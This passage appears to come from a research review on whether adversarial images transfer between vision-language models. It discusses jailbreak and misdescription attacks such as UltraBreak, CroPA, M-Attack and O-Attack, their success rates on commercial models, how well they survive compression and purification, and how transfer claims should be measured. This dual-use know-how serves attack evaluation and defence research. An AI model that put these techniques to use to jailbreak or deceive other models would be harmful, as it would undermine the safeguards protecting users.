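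This would explain why jailbreaking eight VLMs took about as many steps as jailbreaking one. There are so many images to choose from that seven extra surrogates hardly narrow the choice, and the optimizer can still succeed without finding anything that all VLMs have in common. If the conjecture is right, adding surrogates will improve transfer little, while constraining the image will help.

The number of possible images can't be the whole explanation, because successful encoder attacks also have a vast number to choose from. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with a budget of 16/255 still has more than 10<sup>228,000</sup> permitted versions. Tightening the budget removes most of them, yet O-Attack transferred less with a tighter budget. Schaeffer and colleagues' own images transferred well when the eight surrogates were near-copies of the victim, even though the number of permitted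 images was no smaller.

A more defensible version of the conjecture is that transfer depends on what share of the images that work on the surrogate also work on the victim. If an attack tries to match the vectors of a fire engine, that share may be high, so giving the optimizer extra freedom does little to reduce transfer. If only a tiny share of the images that jailbreak a surrogate would jailbreak another model, an unconstrained optimizer will almost certainly stop at one that doesn't. This version is compatible with the projector explanation, which would explain why the share is so small.

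### Exact text and overfitting

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* attributes poor transfer to overfitting, and in particular to the use of exact text as the target. The usual end-to-end loss rewards only the next token of a fixed answer. If that token is "engine", making "truck" more likely does not lower the loss. The paper argues that this makes the loss rise and fall sharply as the image changes, and that the optimizer finds patterns that work only for the surrogate.

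Its method, UltraBreak, gives partial credit for related words. Each token has a vector in the language model, and UltraBreak averages these vectors according to the probability that the model gives each token. It then compares this average with the vectors of the target text:

$$\mu_t = \sum_{v} p_t(v)\, e_v, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-\cos\big(\mu_t,\; \textstyle\sum_{j\ge t} w_{tj}\,e_{y_j}\big)\Big)$$

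Here e<sub>v</sub> is the vector for token v, y is the target text, and T is its length. The weights w<sub>tj</sub> spread the target at each position over the current token and later ones, so the model can be rewarded for approaching the meaning in a different order.

UltraBreak also constrains the image. At each step, it randomly moves, rotates and resizes the image and penalizes sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. The researchers removed the two ingredients one at a time, so the study also tests the degrees-of-freedom conjecture. The table gives success rates on AdvBench requests, with Qwen2-VL as the surrogate.

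| What the model received | Qwen2-VL (surrogate) | Qwen-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | GLM-4.1V | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraBreak's prompt wording, no image | 10.19% | 10.38% | 0.38% | 2.12% | 91.15% |
| Image without the constraints | 63.27% | 27.69% | 2.31% | 9.42% | 80.00% |
| Image with an exact-text target | 57.69% | 51.54% | 2.88% | 17.31% | 88.85% |
| Full method | 72.69% | 71.92% | 35.77% | 30.00% | 92.88% |

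We can learn almost nothing about the image's effect from LLaVA-1.6, because the prompt wording alone succeeded 91% of the time. Across the other three victim models, the average success rate was 4% with the wording alone, 13% without the constraints, 24% with the exact-text target and 46% with the full method. The pattern was similar for these models on SafeBench, another collection of requests, where the averages were 24%, 41%, 46% and 66%, in the same order.

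Adding constraints and replacing the exact-text target therefore both seem to help. Removing the constraints reduced transfer at least as much as restoring the exact-text target, which supports Schaeffer and colleagues' prediction that constraints would improve transfer. On Qwen2.5-VL, neither change helped much without the other. Despite the many requests, the evidence is limited because the researchers tested only one image for each version of the method. Another run might give a different gap between the two versions that used only one of the changes.

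The paper goes further and says that earlier attacks failed because exact-text targets made the loss jagged. Its evidence includes plots of the loss around an image as the pixels change in two random directions, which look much smoother with the new target. But it also says that the constraints make the loss more jagged. The new target may mostly fix a problem the constraints create, which would not explain why earlier attacks without those constraints failed.

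Exact-text targets can also produce attacks that transfer. GCG strings are optimized to produce a fixed opening, and they sometimes work on other language models. Gupta and colleagues found that when these strings worked on the Prismatic VLMs, some of the harmful answers did not resemble the target text. Cheng and colleagues optimized an end-to-end attack for one exact word, and it transferred moderately well to related VLMs once they printed random words on the pictures. Schaeffer and colleagues' images were overfitted to the surrogate models rather than to a few sentences, since they still worked on new requests. A more flexible text target addresses that kind of overfitting only indirectly.

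The constraints' effect on the image may be a better clue to why some attacks transfer. Without them, UltraBreak's image has no recognizable structure. With random transformations, shapes resembling letters appear, and the penalty on sharp differences makes them cleaner. The researchers suggest that these shapes transfer because VLMs of many designs learn to read text in pictures. Nie and colleagues report that O-Attack's perturbations contain clearer outlines of the target than weaker attacks' perturbations do.

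These observations fit the idea that images transfer when they contain something many models have learned to recognize. A fire engine has a familiar appearance, but there is no obvious picture of "comply with every request", except perhaps written text. FigStep's pictures of written requests worked on all four open models that Chen and colleagues attacked. UltraBreak did not test whether the letter-like shapes in its images cause the jailbreak, for example by removing only those shapes.

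## How prompts, image processing and model updates affect transfer

Most transfer tests treat the victim as a fixed set of weights that receives the attacker's image intact, with a question like the one used in the attack. In practice, the user chooses the question, software resizes and often compresses the picture, and the company can replace the model at any time. The formula for a VLM's answer therefore needs one more function, g, for whatever happens to the picture before it reaches the encoder:

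$$\text{answer} = L\big(P(E(g(x+\delta))),\, q\big)$$

An image that works with one combination of processing, prompt and weights may fail with another.

### Different questions about the same image

An end-to-end attack computes its gradient with particular prompts, so it can overfit to them just as it can overfit to a surrogate. Luo, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies*, measured this on the open VLM OpenFlamingo. They altered photographs within a budget of 16/255 to make the model answer "unknown" whatever the user asked, and counted only exact matches as successes. They tested each image on the model used to make it, so the table shows only transfer across prompts.

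| How they made the image | General questions | Questions about that picture | Classification | Captioning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With one prompt | 24% | 39% | 21% | 5% | 22% |
| With ten prompts | 67% | 86% | 64% | 31% | 62% |
| With ten prompts and CroPA | 92% | 98% | 70% | 34% | 74% |

An image made with one prompt failed more than three quarters of the time, even on its own surrogate. Using several prompts helped a great deal, but using more than ten added little.

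CroPA, their own method, makes the prompts harder as the attack proceeds:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\max_{\delta_q}\; -\log p_\theta\big(t \mid x+\delta,\, q+\delta_q\big)$$

Here δ_q is a small change to the prompt's vectors that makes the target answer less likely, so the image has to produce that answer despite the change. The attacker drops δ_q once the image is finished. When Luo and colleagues converted the altered vectors back to the nearest words, they got the original prompt, so the method covers variations that no real wording would produce.

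*Revisiting CroPA* (2025), a reproducibility study, confirms that CroPA transfers across prompts better than the simpler methods. *CroPA++*, a follow-up paper, says that such attacks are sensitive to how the perturbation is initialized and generalize poorly to other images.

CroPA transferred poorly between models. Luo and colleagues report success rates near zero between models with very different designs, and around 10% between InstructBLIP and BLIP-2. Schaeffer and colleagues' jailbreak images likewise failed on new models, though they worked on new requests. An image that works with many prompts therefore still needs to be tested on other models.

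Cheng and colleagues got a higher rate, 21.6%, when they transferred their plain attack from InstructBLIP to the same version of BLIP-2. But they asked the model only for a description and counted the attack as a success if the target word appeared anywhere in the answer, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the wording of the request matters. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100 variants of "describe the image" and retested their images on all 13 victim models. In separate tests, they kept the original request but added faint noise to the images or blurred them. The table shows average results for the attack that prints random words on the picture during optimization.

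| Victims | Original request | 100 rewordings | Faint noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2, four versions | 54% | 52% | 54% | 56% |
| InstructBLIP, two versions | 62% | 48% | 50% | 49% |
| MiniGPT-4, two versions | 26% | 28% | 28% | 28% |
| LLaVA, five versions | 18% | 17% | 18% | 19% |

Rewording the prompt changed the rate by about five points or less on 11 of the 13 victims. The rate fell by 12 and 16 points on the other two, both InstructBLIP models, but rewording is probably not the reason. Their rates fell by about as much when the pictures were blurred, even though the blur left the pictures effectively unchanged. With the settings in the paper, it gives each neighbouring pixel a weight of only about 2 × 10<sup>-22</sup>. The odd figure is probably the original 62%, perhaps because the researchers ran that test somewhat differently.

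The blur serves as an unplanned control. It changed the rates on the other 11 victim models by up to four points, so most of the small changes under rewording could be random variation too.

However, all 100 rewordings ask for a description. The results show that the exact wording matters little for this attack, but not that the images would work with a different kind of question. Luo and colleagues also varied the task, which may be why their single-prompt images did so badly.

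Encoder attacks should depend less on the prompt, because their objective doesn't include it. If a VLM's encoder receives only the picture, it produces the same vectors whatever the user asks. Some of the evidence fits this. Dong and colleagues' images still fooled Bard when they reworded the request, and Nie and colleagues' images still worked when they asked GPT-5.5 whether a picture contained violence. But the main success rates on commercial models come from requests for a description, such as Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's example, "Describe this image." These attacks mainly change what the picture as a whole appears to show, so a model might still correctly answer a question about one small detail.

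Other images in the conversation can also make an attack less effective. When Luo and colleagues put two example images in the prompt, CroPA's average success rate fell from 74% to 70%, and the rate for the simpler ten-prompt attack fell from 62% to 54%.

### What processing does to a perturbation

Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels. Liu and Lao made their images at 448 by 448 pixels, but BLIP-2 takes 224 by 224, so each pixel it receives is the average of four. If the perturbation changes those four by +16, −16, +16 and −16, the average change is zero and the perturbation disappears from that pixel. If all four change by +16, the average also changes by +16. Shrinking therefore removes fine patterns but keeps coarse ones. Liu and Lao suggest this as one reason their images never changed BLIP-2's answers, though they did not test it separately.

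Cropping removes part of the perturbation and shifts the rest. Many vision encoders divide the image into a fixed grid of patches, so a pattern that exactly filled one patch may then be split between two.

JPEG compression divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds the strength c of each pattern to a multiple of a step size s:

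$$c' = s\cdot\mathrm{round}(c/s)$$

Suppose the step s is 20 and the pattern's original strength is 3. If the attack raises the strength to 8, both values round to zero and the change disappears. If the attack raises it to 12, the result rounds to 20, so compression enlarges the change from 9 to 20. The steps are generally bigger for fine patterns, so compression damages those most.

Some defences reduce the number of colours instead. Four-bit colour leaves 16 levels per channel, about 17 brightness steps apart. A change of two steps moves a pixel to a different level about 12% of the time, and a change of 16 steps about 94% of the time. This defence would therefore erase most of a 2/255 perturbation but do little against one that uses the full 16/255.

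Added noise, by contrast, leaves the perturbation in place and puts random changes on top. In the linear account by Goodfellow and colleagues, the effects of an attacker's changes add up, while those of random changes mostly cancel. For a picture with 150,528 values, noise of the same size as the attack would move the output only about 1/390 as much. The noise in Cheng and colleagues' test was also much fainter than the attack, with a standard deviation of 0.005, or about 1.3 brightness steps if pixels run from 0 to 1. The attack's survival is therefore unsurprising, and it is weak evidence of how the attack would fare against stronger defences.

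### Tests with compression and purification

A more ambitious defence, purification, uses a neural network to clean the picture before the VLM receives it. Diffusion purification, for example, adds noise to the picture and then has an image generator remove it, which is meant to remove the perturbation too. *CoDefend* (2025) fine-tunes the image generator Stable Diffusion for this purpose on pairs of adversarial and clean pictures. The paper notes that purification works with any VLM, and attributes the effect of simpler defences such as JPEG and downsampling to their disruption of fine-grained patterns.

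The evidence suggests that these defences weaken transferred attacks but do not stop them. Grounding-Driven Attack (Zhang and colleagues) reports that an encoder attack succeeded 43.25% of the time on average without a defence, 29.39% with JPEG compression and 25.83% with diffusion purification. Purification therefore cut the average success rate by about two fifths, but the attack still succeeded 54.0% of the time on OpenFlamingo.

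The defences may have worked somewhat better than these figures suggest. The attack was untargeted, so any spoiled caption counted as a success, but compression and purification can also spoil captions by damaging the image. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that JPEG may reduce the quality of clean images. To separate the two effects, a test would need to put clean images through the same processing and subtract their rate of spoiled captions.

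Targeted attacks largely avoid this problem, because damage alone is unlikely to make a picture of a cat resemble a fire engine. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* tests six defences on six commercial models, with 100 pairs of source and target pictures per model. Its attack succeeded 80.3% of the time after JPEG compression at quality 75, and 68.8% on average across all six defences, which also included four-bit colour, a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, and learned purification. MPCAttack, a rival method, reached 64.0% with JPEG and 49.5% on average.

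This is strong evidence that attacks designed to make a model give a chosen false description can survive ordinary image processing. A likely reason is that these attacks no longer rely on the fine patterns that processing removes. For instance, M-Attack's random cropping favours changes that still work after being shifted and resized. Random transformations may therefore help an attack survive processing for the same reason they help it transfer to other models.

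*Forbid Your Attention* (2026) tests four defences stronger than image compression on Qwen2-VL: adversarial fine-tuning, frequency filtering, random transformations and a consistency check on the image's tokens. They lowered the success rates of all the attacks compared. The paper reports its transfer tests separately, so these results are better evidence about the defences than about transfer.

### Reasoning before answering

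A model that reasons step by step before answering might detect that an image is suspicious. It could also reason carefully from a false premise, because the encoder encodes the image incorrectly before the reasoning begins.

Jia and colleagues' FOA-Attack had a success rate of about 16% against Claude 3.7 both with and without reasoning, so there is no sign that reasoning affected the attack. But they tested the reasoning version on only 100 images, so the true rate for that version could be anywhere from about 10% to 24% due to sampling error alone.

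Reasoning might help more against jailbreaks, since the harmful request is still in the text and the model can re-examine it. It isn't a complete defence, because UltraBreak's image considerably raised the attack success rate on GLM-4.1V-Thinking, an open reasoning model. The test didn't include the same model without reasoning, so we can't tell whether reasoning reduced the effect.

### Filters, refusals and version changes

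Testing a commercial chatbot means testing a whole product, which may resize uploads, add hidden instructions, block suspicious pictures and refuse some requests. Any of these could make an attack fail. For instance, Dong and colleagues' error rate for Bing Chat depends on whether one counts the images it refused, and either way, we don't know how the underlying model would have responded to them.

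A company can also update a product's model, filters or image resizing without notice and under the same name, and outsiders may be unable to go back to the earlier version. Even modest updates could matter, because Schaeffer and colleagues' jailbreak image lost much of its effect as the victim model received further training. An attack on the vision encoder might survive an update that leaves the encoder unchanged, but outsiders usually can't tell which parts have changed. A success rate on a commercial chatbot therefore applies only to one product on one date, and a later team that gets a different rate may not have made a mistake.

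Liu and Lao's failed trial with GPT-4o shows how little a single test establishes. They uploaded one altered screenshot through the ChatGPT website, with the question that had worked on Qwen2.5-VL. If an upload has a chance p of success and the trials are independent, the chance that n uploads all fail is

$$(1-p)^n$$

An attack that succeeds 95% of the time would still fail on a single upload 5% of the time, so one failed upload rules out almost nothing except near-certain success. By the same standard, a hundred failures in a row would put the attack's success rate below about 3%, but only for that image, question and version of the product.

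Liu and Lao suggest that GPT-4o may have learned to handle noisy uploads, or that it can check individual pixels against the meaning of the whole picture. One trial can't distinguish these explanations from the website resizing the file, or from randomness in the model's output. At one point they state that the attack does not work on deployed frontier systems, which is far too broad a conclusion from one upload to one chatbot.

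## What a claim of robust transfer has to show

Researchers use "transferable" in three senses when they describe an attack. An existence claim is that some image made on one model fools some other model. An average-rate claim is that an attack has a certain average success rate on a named set of victim models. A robustness claim is that the attack will also work on untested models, with other questions and after ordinary image processing. Good evidence for an existence claim can provide almost no support for a robustness claim.

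### Evidence for each claim

A single image can support an existence claim, as long as the unaltered picture doesn't have the same effect and the altered one works repeatedly. Repetition matters most when researchers have tried many images. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, tested several targeted attacks on photographs from Flickr30K. (This is not the Li team behind M-Attack.) Two weak attacks, AnyAttack and COA, succeeded between 1.3% and 1.9% of the time on four commercial models. These rates are so low and alike that many of the successes may be chance resemblances between photographs. If so, an attack that did nothing could produce a dozen or more apparent successes in 1,000 tries, any of which would look convincing as an example.

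A claim about an average transfer rate needs a fixed scoring rule, a baseline, a list of victim models and enough images. It also applies only to the kind of image tested. In untargeted tests on the same four commercial models, Li, Xu and colleagues found that M-Attack averaged 78.7% on ImageNet photographs and X-Transfer averaged 49.0%. On Flickr30K photographs, X-Transfer scored higher, averaging 46.9% to M-Attack's 35.8%.

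A robustness claim needs victims that played no part in the design of the attack, and they should have different vision encoders. It also depends on the worst results more than on the average. If the victims were a random sample of all VLMs, a simple formula would give the number needed. After testing k victims, we could be 95% confident that the share of all VLMs on which the attack does better than its lowest observed rate is at least

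$$c = 0.05^{1/k}$$

c is 79% for 13 victims and 88% for 24, and it reaches 95% only at 59. Real samples are less informative than this because researchers pick models that are popular or easy to run, and many of those models are related.

O-Attack has some of the broadest evidence. Its lowest success rate on 24 victims was 49.2%, so under the random-sample assumption it would exceed that rate on at least 88% of VLMs. But the 24 include two Qwen models and two Llama models, so the draws are not independent. Nie and colleagues also asked six commercial models ordinary questions about the altered pictures. Accuracy fell on all six, from an average of 60.7% on unaltered pictures to 16.1%. This is good evidence that the disruption carries over to other questions, although a wrong answer need not be one the attacker wanted. Their main experiments vary the victim and the question but not the image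 processing.

### Why a failed search does not show safety

If a company attacks its own model with 100 altered images and none works, that attack probably has a low success rate on similar images, but another attack might do far better.

In *SGHA-Attack*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared attacks on GPT-4o using 100 pairs of pictures and target descriptions, all with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The oldest attack, Zhao and colleagues' encoder attack aimed at a generated picture of the target, never succeeded. M-Attack succeeded 47% of the time, and Wang, Luo and colleagues' own method, SGHA-Attack, succeeded 79% of the time. SGHA-Attack aims at several generated pictures of the target and matches the surrogate's middle layers as well as its last one. A safety test that used only the oldest attack would have found no working images, although one existed within the same budget for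 at least 79 of the 100 pictures.

The failed jailbreaks have the same limitation. Schaeffer and colleagues could jailbreak each VLM they attacked directly, so working images existed for those models. The failure of images made on other models shows only that working images were hard to find without attacking the target directly.

A failed search is still useful evidence about the method used, especially if the researchers show that they could have detected a success. Chen and colleagues showed this with FigStep, which jailbroke the same open victim models under the same scoring. Stating the smallest effect the test could have found also helps.

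### Averages and extremes

The results of Cheng and colleagues show the effect of choosing one summary over another. They tried to make 13 VLMs use a chosen word. When they printed random words on the pictures during optimization, their attack had the following success rates.

| Summary of the same results | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Highest of the 13 victims | 66.1% |
| Average of the eight victims given images made on InstructBLIP | 48.9% |
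| Average of all 13 | 37.0% |
| Median of the 13 | 26.9% |
| Average of the five victims given images made on LLaVA-1.5 | 18.0% |
| Lowest of the 13 | 10.0% |

An abstract could truthfully say that the attack succeeds "up to 66%" of the time, "37% on average" or "as low as 10%". The average is the most informative of the three, but no victim model had a rate between 27% and 42%. The average also depends on how many models related to each surrogate the researchers happened to include. Weighting the two groups of victims equally would make it 33%.

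Even "37% on average" needs a qualification, because it combines images made on two surrogates, and no single image in these results was tested on all 13 victims.

The data strongly support the claim that some altered images transfer to each victim. No victim used the chosen word for an unaltered photograph, while even the most resistant one used it for 30 of the 300 altered photographs. The data also support a claim about the average transfer rate, as long as it names the victims and surrogates. They don't show that transfer is robust, because every victim had the same type of vision encoder as its surrogate.

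### Sampling error

A success rate measured on a limited number of images will differ somewhat from the attack's true rate. If the true rate is p and the test uses n independent images, about 95% of measured rates will fall within this margin of it:

$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a true rate of 50%, 100 images give a margin of 9.8 percentage points. A test would therefore usually measure something between 40% and 60%. To get the margin down to 5 points, n has to be at least

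$$\frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.05^2} \approx 384.2$$

which means 385 images. With 1,000 images the margin is about 3 points. The formula works badly near 0% and 100%, where the interval is lopsided. If 95 of 100 images succeed, the true rate is probably between 89% and 98%.

Testing the same images on more victim models adds less independent evidence than the number of results suggests, because some pictures are easier to alter convincingly than others, and an easy picture may succeed on all of them. Cheng and colleagues tested 300 photographs on 13 victim models, and far fewer than the resulting 3,900 results are independent.

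Small differences between attacks or models can therefore mislead. Nie and colleagues conclude that reasoning before answering can amplify O-Attack's effect, partly because its success rate on GPT-5.5 rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with a high level of reasoning. Both rates are whole numbers, which suggests that the test used 100 images. The images were probably the same in both conditions, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many changed from failure to success and how many changed from success to failure. If 14 changed to success and 8 to failure, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. If six changed to success and none changed back, the evidence would be much stronger. The result is weak evidence that reasoning makes the attack more effective, though it is good evidence that reasoning is not a strong defence.

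Their tests of individual components have a similar weakness. The rates for the full O-Attack come from 1,000 images, but those for its weakened versions are whole numbers, so they may come from only 100. Removing the random switching of parts of the encoders lowered the rate by about ten points on average across six models. If all six were tested on the same 100 images, the true effect could easily be several points larger or smaller.

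### One attack, many scores

M-Attack is a good test of how well reported rates hold up, because several later papers use it as a baseline. These are its targeted success rates on three commercial models, all at 16/255:

| Who tested M-Attack | Images | What counted as success | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack's own paper | 100 | Similarity above 0.3 | 95% | 78% | 29% |
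| Li, Xu and colleagues, ImageNet | 1,000 | Similarity above 0.5 | 57.6% | 49.2% | 3.5% |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues | 100 | Match with a target text, judged by GPT-4 | 47% | 45% | 7% |
| Li, Xu and colleagues, Flickr30K | 1,000 | Similarity to human captions above 0.5 | 9.7% | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The success rate on GPT-4o ranges from 95% to below 10% for what is nominally the same attack on the same model.

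The cutoff probably explains part of the difference between the first two rows. On ImageNet, the average similarity between GPT-4o's descriptions of the altered and target pictures was 0.48, so lowering the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.3 could turn many failures into successes. The small sample also favoured M-Attack, whose developers measured only 86.8% on GPT-4o with 1,000 images, a bigger drop than sampling error would normally explain. They also compared versions of the attack on 100 images, and if these were the images in the small sample, the final design may have suited them unusually well.

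The second and third rows show similar results from two teams that used stricter definitions of success. The gaps on Gemini and Claude are within sampling error, and the gap of about 11 points on GPT-4o is only just outside it. Their agreement suggests that M-Attack reaches its target on GPT-4o about half the time by these stricter definitions.

The last row is harder to explain. Li, Xu and colleagues suggest that success was rarer on Flickr30K because each photograph has five human captions, which describe it from different perspectives. The rates partly support this, since they are multiples of 0.02 percentage points, as they would be if the researchers compared each of 1,000 answers with five captions separately. An answer that matched only one caption would then count as one success and four failures.

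But the captions can't be the whole explanation. In the untargeted test, an attack succeeds if the model's description is unlike the original picture's captions, so if comparing answers with human captions lowers similarity scores, it should make untargeted success more common. COA's untargeted rate on GPT-4o did rise, from 7.4% on ImageNet to 19.5% on Flickr30K, but M-Attack's fell from 91.7% to 36.6%. M-Attack itself was apparently much less effective on the Flickr30K photographs.

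The results on Claude 3.5 show why a baseline is necessary. With Flickr30K photographs, M-Attack had an untargeted success rate of 51.6%, and COA, which almost never produced its target, had 51.4%. Many of Claude's descriptions of unaltered pictures might also have counted as successes.

The gap is even wider at half the budget. M-Attack's paper reports 82% on GPT-4o at 8/255, while Wang, Luo and colleagues measured 4%. Besides scoring the attack differently, they weakened it by running only 100 optimization steps at that budget, compared with M-Attack's usual 300. Their results can't separate the effect of the smaller budget from that of running fewer steps.

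Results on newer models vary just as much. On GPT-5, Li, Xu and colleagues measured 67.6% for M-Attack, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy reported 96% with the lower threshold and 100 images. Nie and colleagues used the stricter threshold on ten later commercial models and measured an average of 36.2%, from 17.0% on Step 3.7 to 52.2% on GLM-4.6V. The rate was 29.1% on GPT-5.4, well below both GPT-5 figures, but 42.8% on Claude 4.6, far above the earlier figures for Claude 3.5. Newer models are therefore not necessarily safer, and a success rate measured on an old model may be too high or too low for its successor.

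### What common protocols have found

A fairer comparison uses the same surrogate, images, budget and scoring for every attack. Wang and colleagues did this for image classifiers in February 2026. They found that some methods failed to beat established baselines, and concluded that some earlier studies may not have compared attacks fairly.

Their results for attacks that modify the gradient calculation show that newer methods are not always better. Momentum, introduced in 2018, had an average success rate of 38.3% across 13 classifiers, including the surrogate. Four later methods did no better, averaging 31.4%, 32.3%, 36.3% and 38.3%. Another later method, GRA, averaged 67.9%. All six succeeded at least 97.5% of the time on the surrogate.

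Attack success rates also need to be compared with the model's error rate on unaltered images. Adding momentum to the basic iterative attack nearly doubled its success rate on an ordinary vision transformer, from 7.5% to 14.5%. On a classifier trained to resist adversarial images, it raised the rate only from 39.7% to 40.6%, probably because that classifier already mislabelled many of the images before anyone altered them.

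In *On Success and Simplicity*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (July 2026) re-examined attacks on image-text matching models. Most recent methods, like SGA, attack the caption both before and after altering the image. The team had tried adding more complex objectives, but these mainly raised success on the surrogate and did little or nothing for transfer. They argue that the last caption change has the same fault, because it fits the caption to an image that already fits the surrogate.

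Their simpler method drops that step. It uses the image to choose which word to replace, and when altering the image, it ignores words that have little to do with the picture. On Flickr30K, they report that it improved transfer by 8.01% to 14.71% over the best earlier method while taking about 36% of the time. This evidence is less neutral than the classifier benchmark because they were promoting their own method. They also added an existing optimizer designed to improve transfer, but they rightly tested its contribution separately to find out how much of the gain comes from simplicity.

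For VLMs too, researchers should judge each added component by its effect on victim models, not on the surrogate, and include strong older attacks at full strength. Ren, Zhao and colleagues' findings about captions are less relevant here, because someone attacking a chatbot's user doesn't normally control the user's question.

The ranking of attacks on classifiers may not hold for VLMs. Wang, Luo and colleagues adapted OPS, one of the most transferable classifier attacks, to make VLMs describe a chosen target. It did worse than Zhao and colleagues' older encoder attack on all six open victim models. On BLIP-2, for example, its success rate was 34.8%, compared with 82.8% for the older attack.

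The ranking of attacks can even reverse within one paper. M-Attack succeeded only 9.9% of the time on BLIP-2, far less often than Zhao and colleagues' older attack, but it worked on GPT-4o, where the older attack always failed. The researchers used an ensemble of three CLIP encoders to attack the commercial models, but their settings suggest that for the open models they matched the surrogate to the victim's own type of encoder, which would make those tests closer to white-box attacks. Testing only one kind of victim would have led to the wrong choice of attack for the other.

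A common protocol is also harder to maintain for VLMs than for classifiers, which have fixed weights and output a single label. A judge has to score a VLM's answer, and a company can withdraw the model.

### What a report should state

Most of the disagreements over M-Attack would be easier to resolve if every paper stated the same few facts beside its success rate. For Nie and colleagues' test of M-Attack on ten commercial models, they would look like this:

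| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Surrogates | Three CLIP encoders, with no queries to the victims |
| Victims | Ten named commercial models |
| Parts shared with the surrogates | Unknown for closed models, but possible to check for those with public weights |
| Goal | A description that matches a chosen picture |
| Budget | 16/255, with 300 steps |
| Scoring | Similarity above 0.5, judged by a language model |
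| Baseline rate | Probably below 1%, since COA averaged 0.6% |
| Average rate | 36.2%, from 1,000 images |
| Spread across victims | 17.0% to 52.2% |

A direct test of the unaltered pictures would give a better baseline and would cost little.

A report also needs to give the exact version of each model and the date of each test, as Dong and colleagues did for Bard and GPT-4V. Researchers should keep the altered images and the models' full answers, so that another team could apply a different judge or threshold to the same answers even after a company has withdrawn its model.
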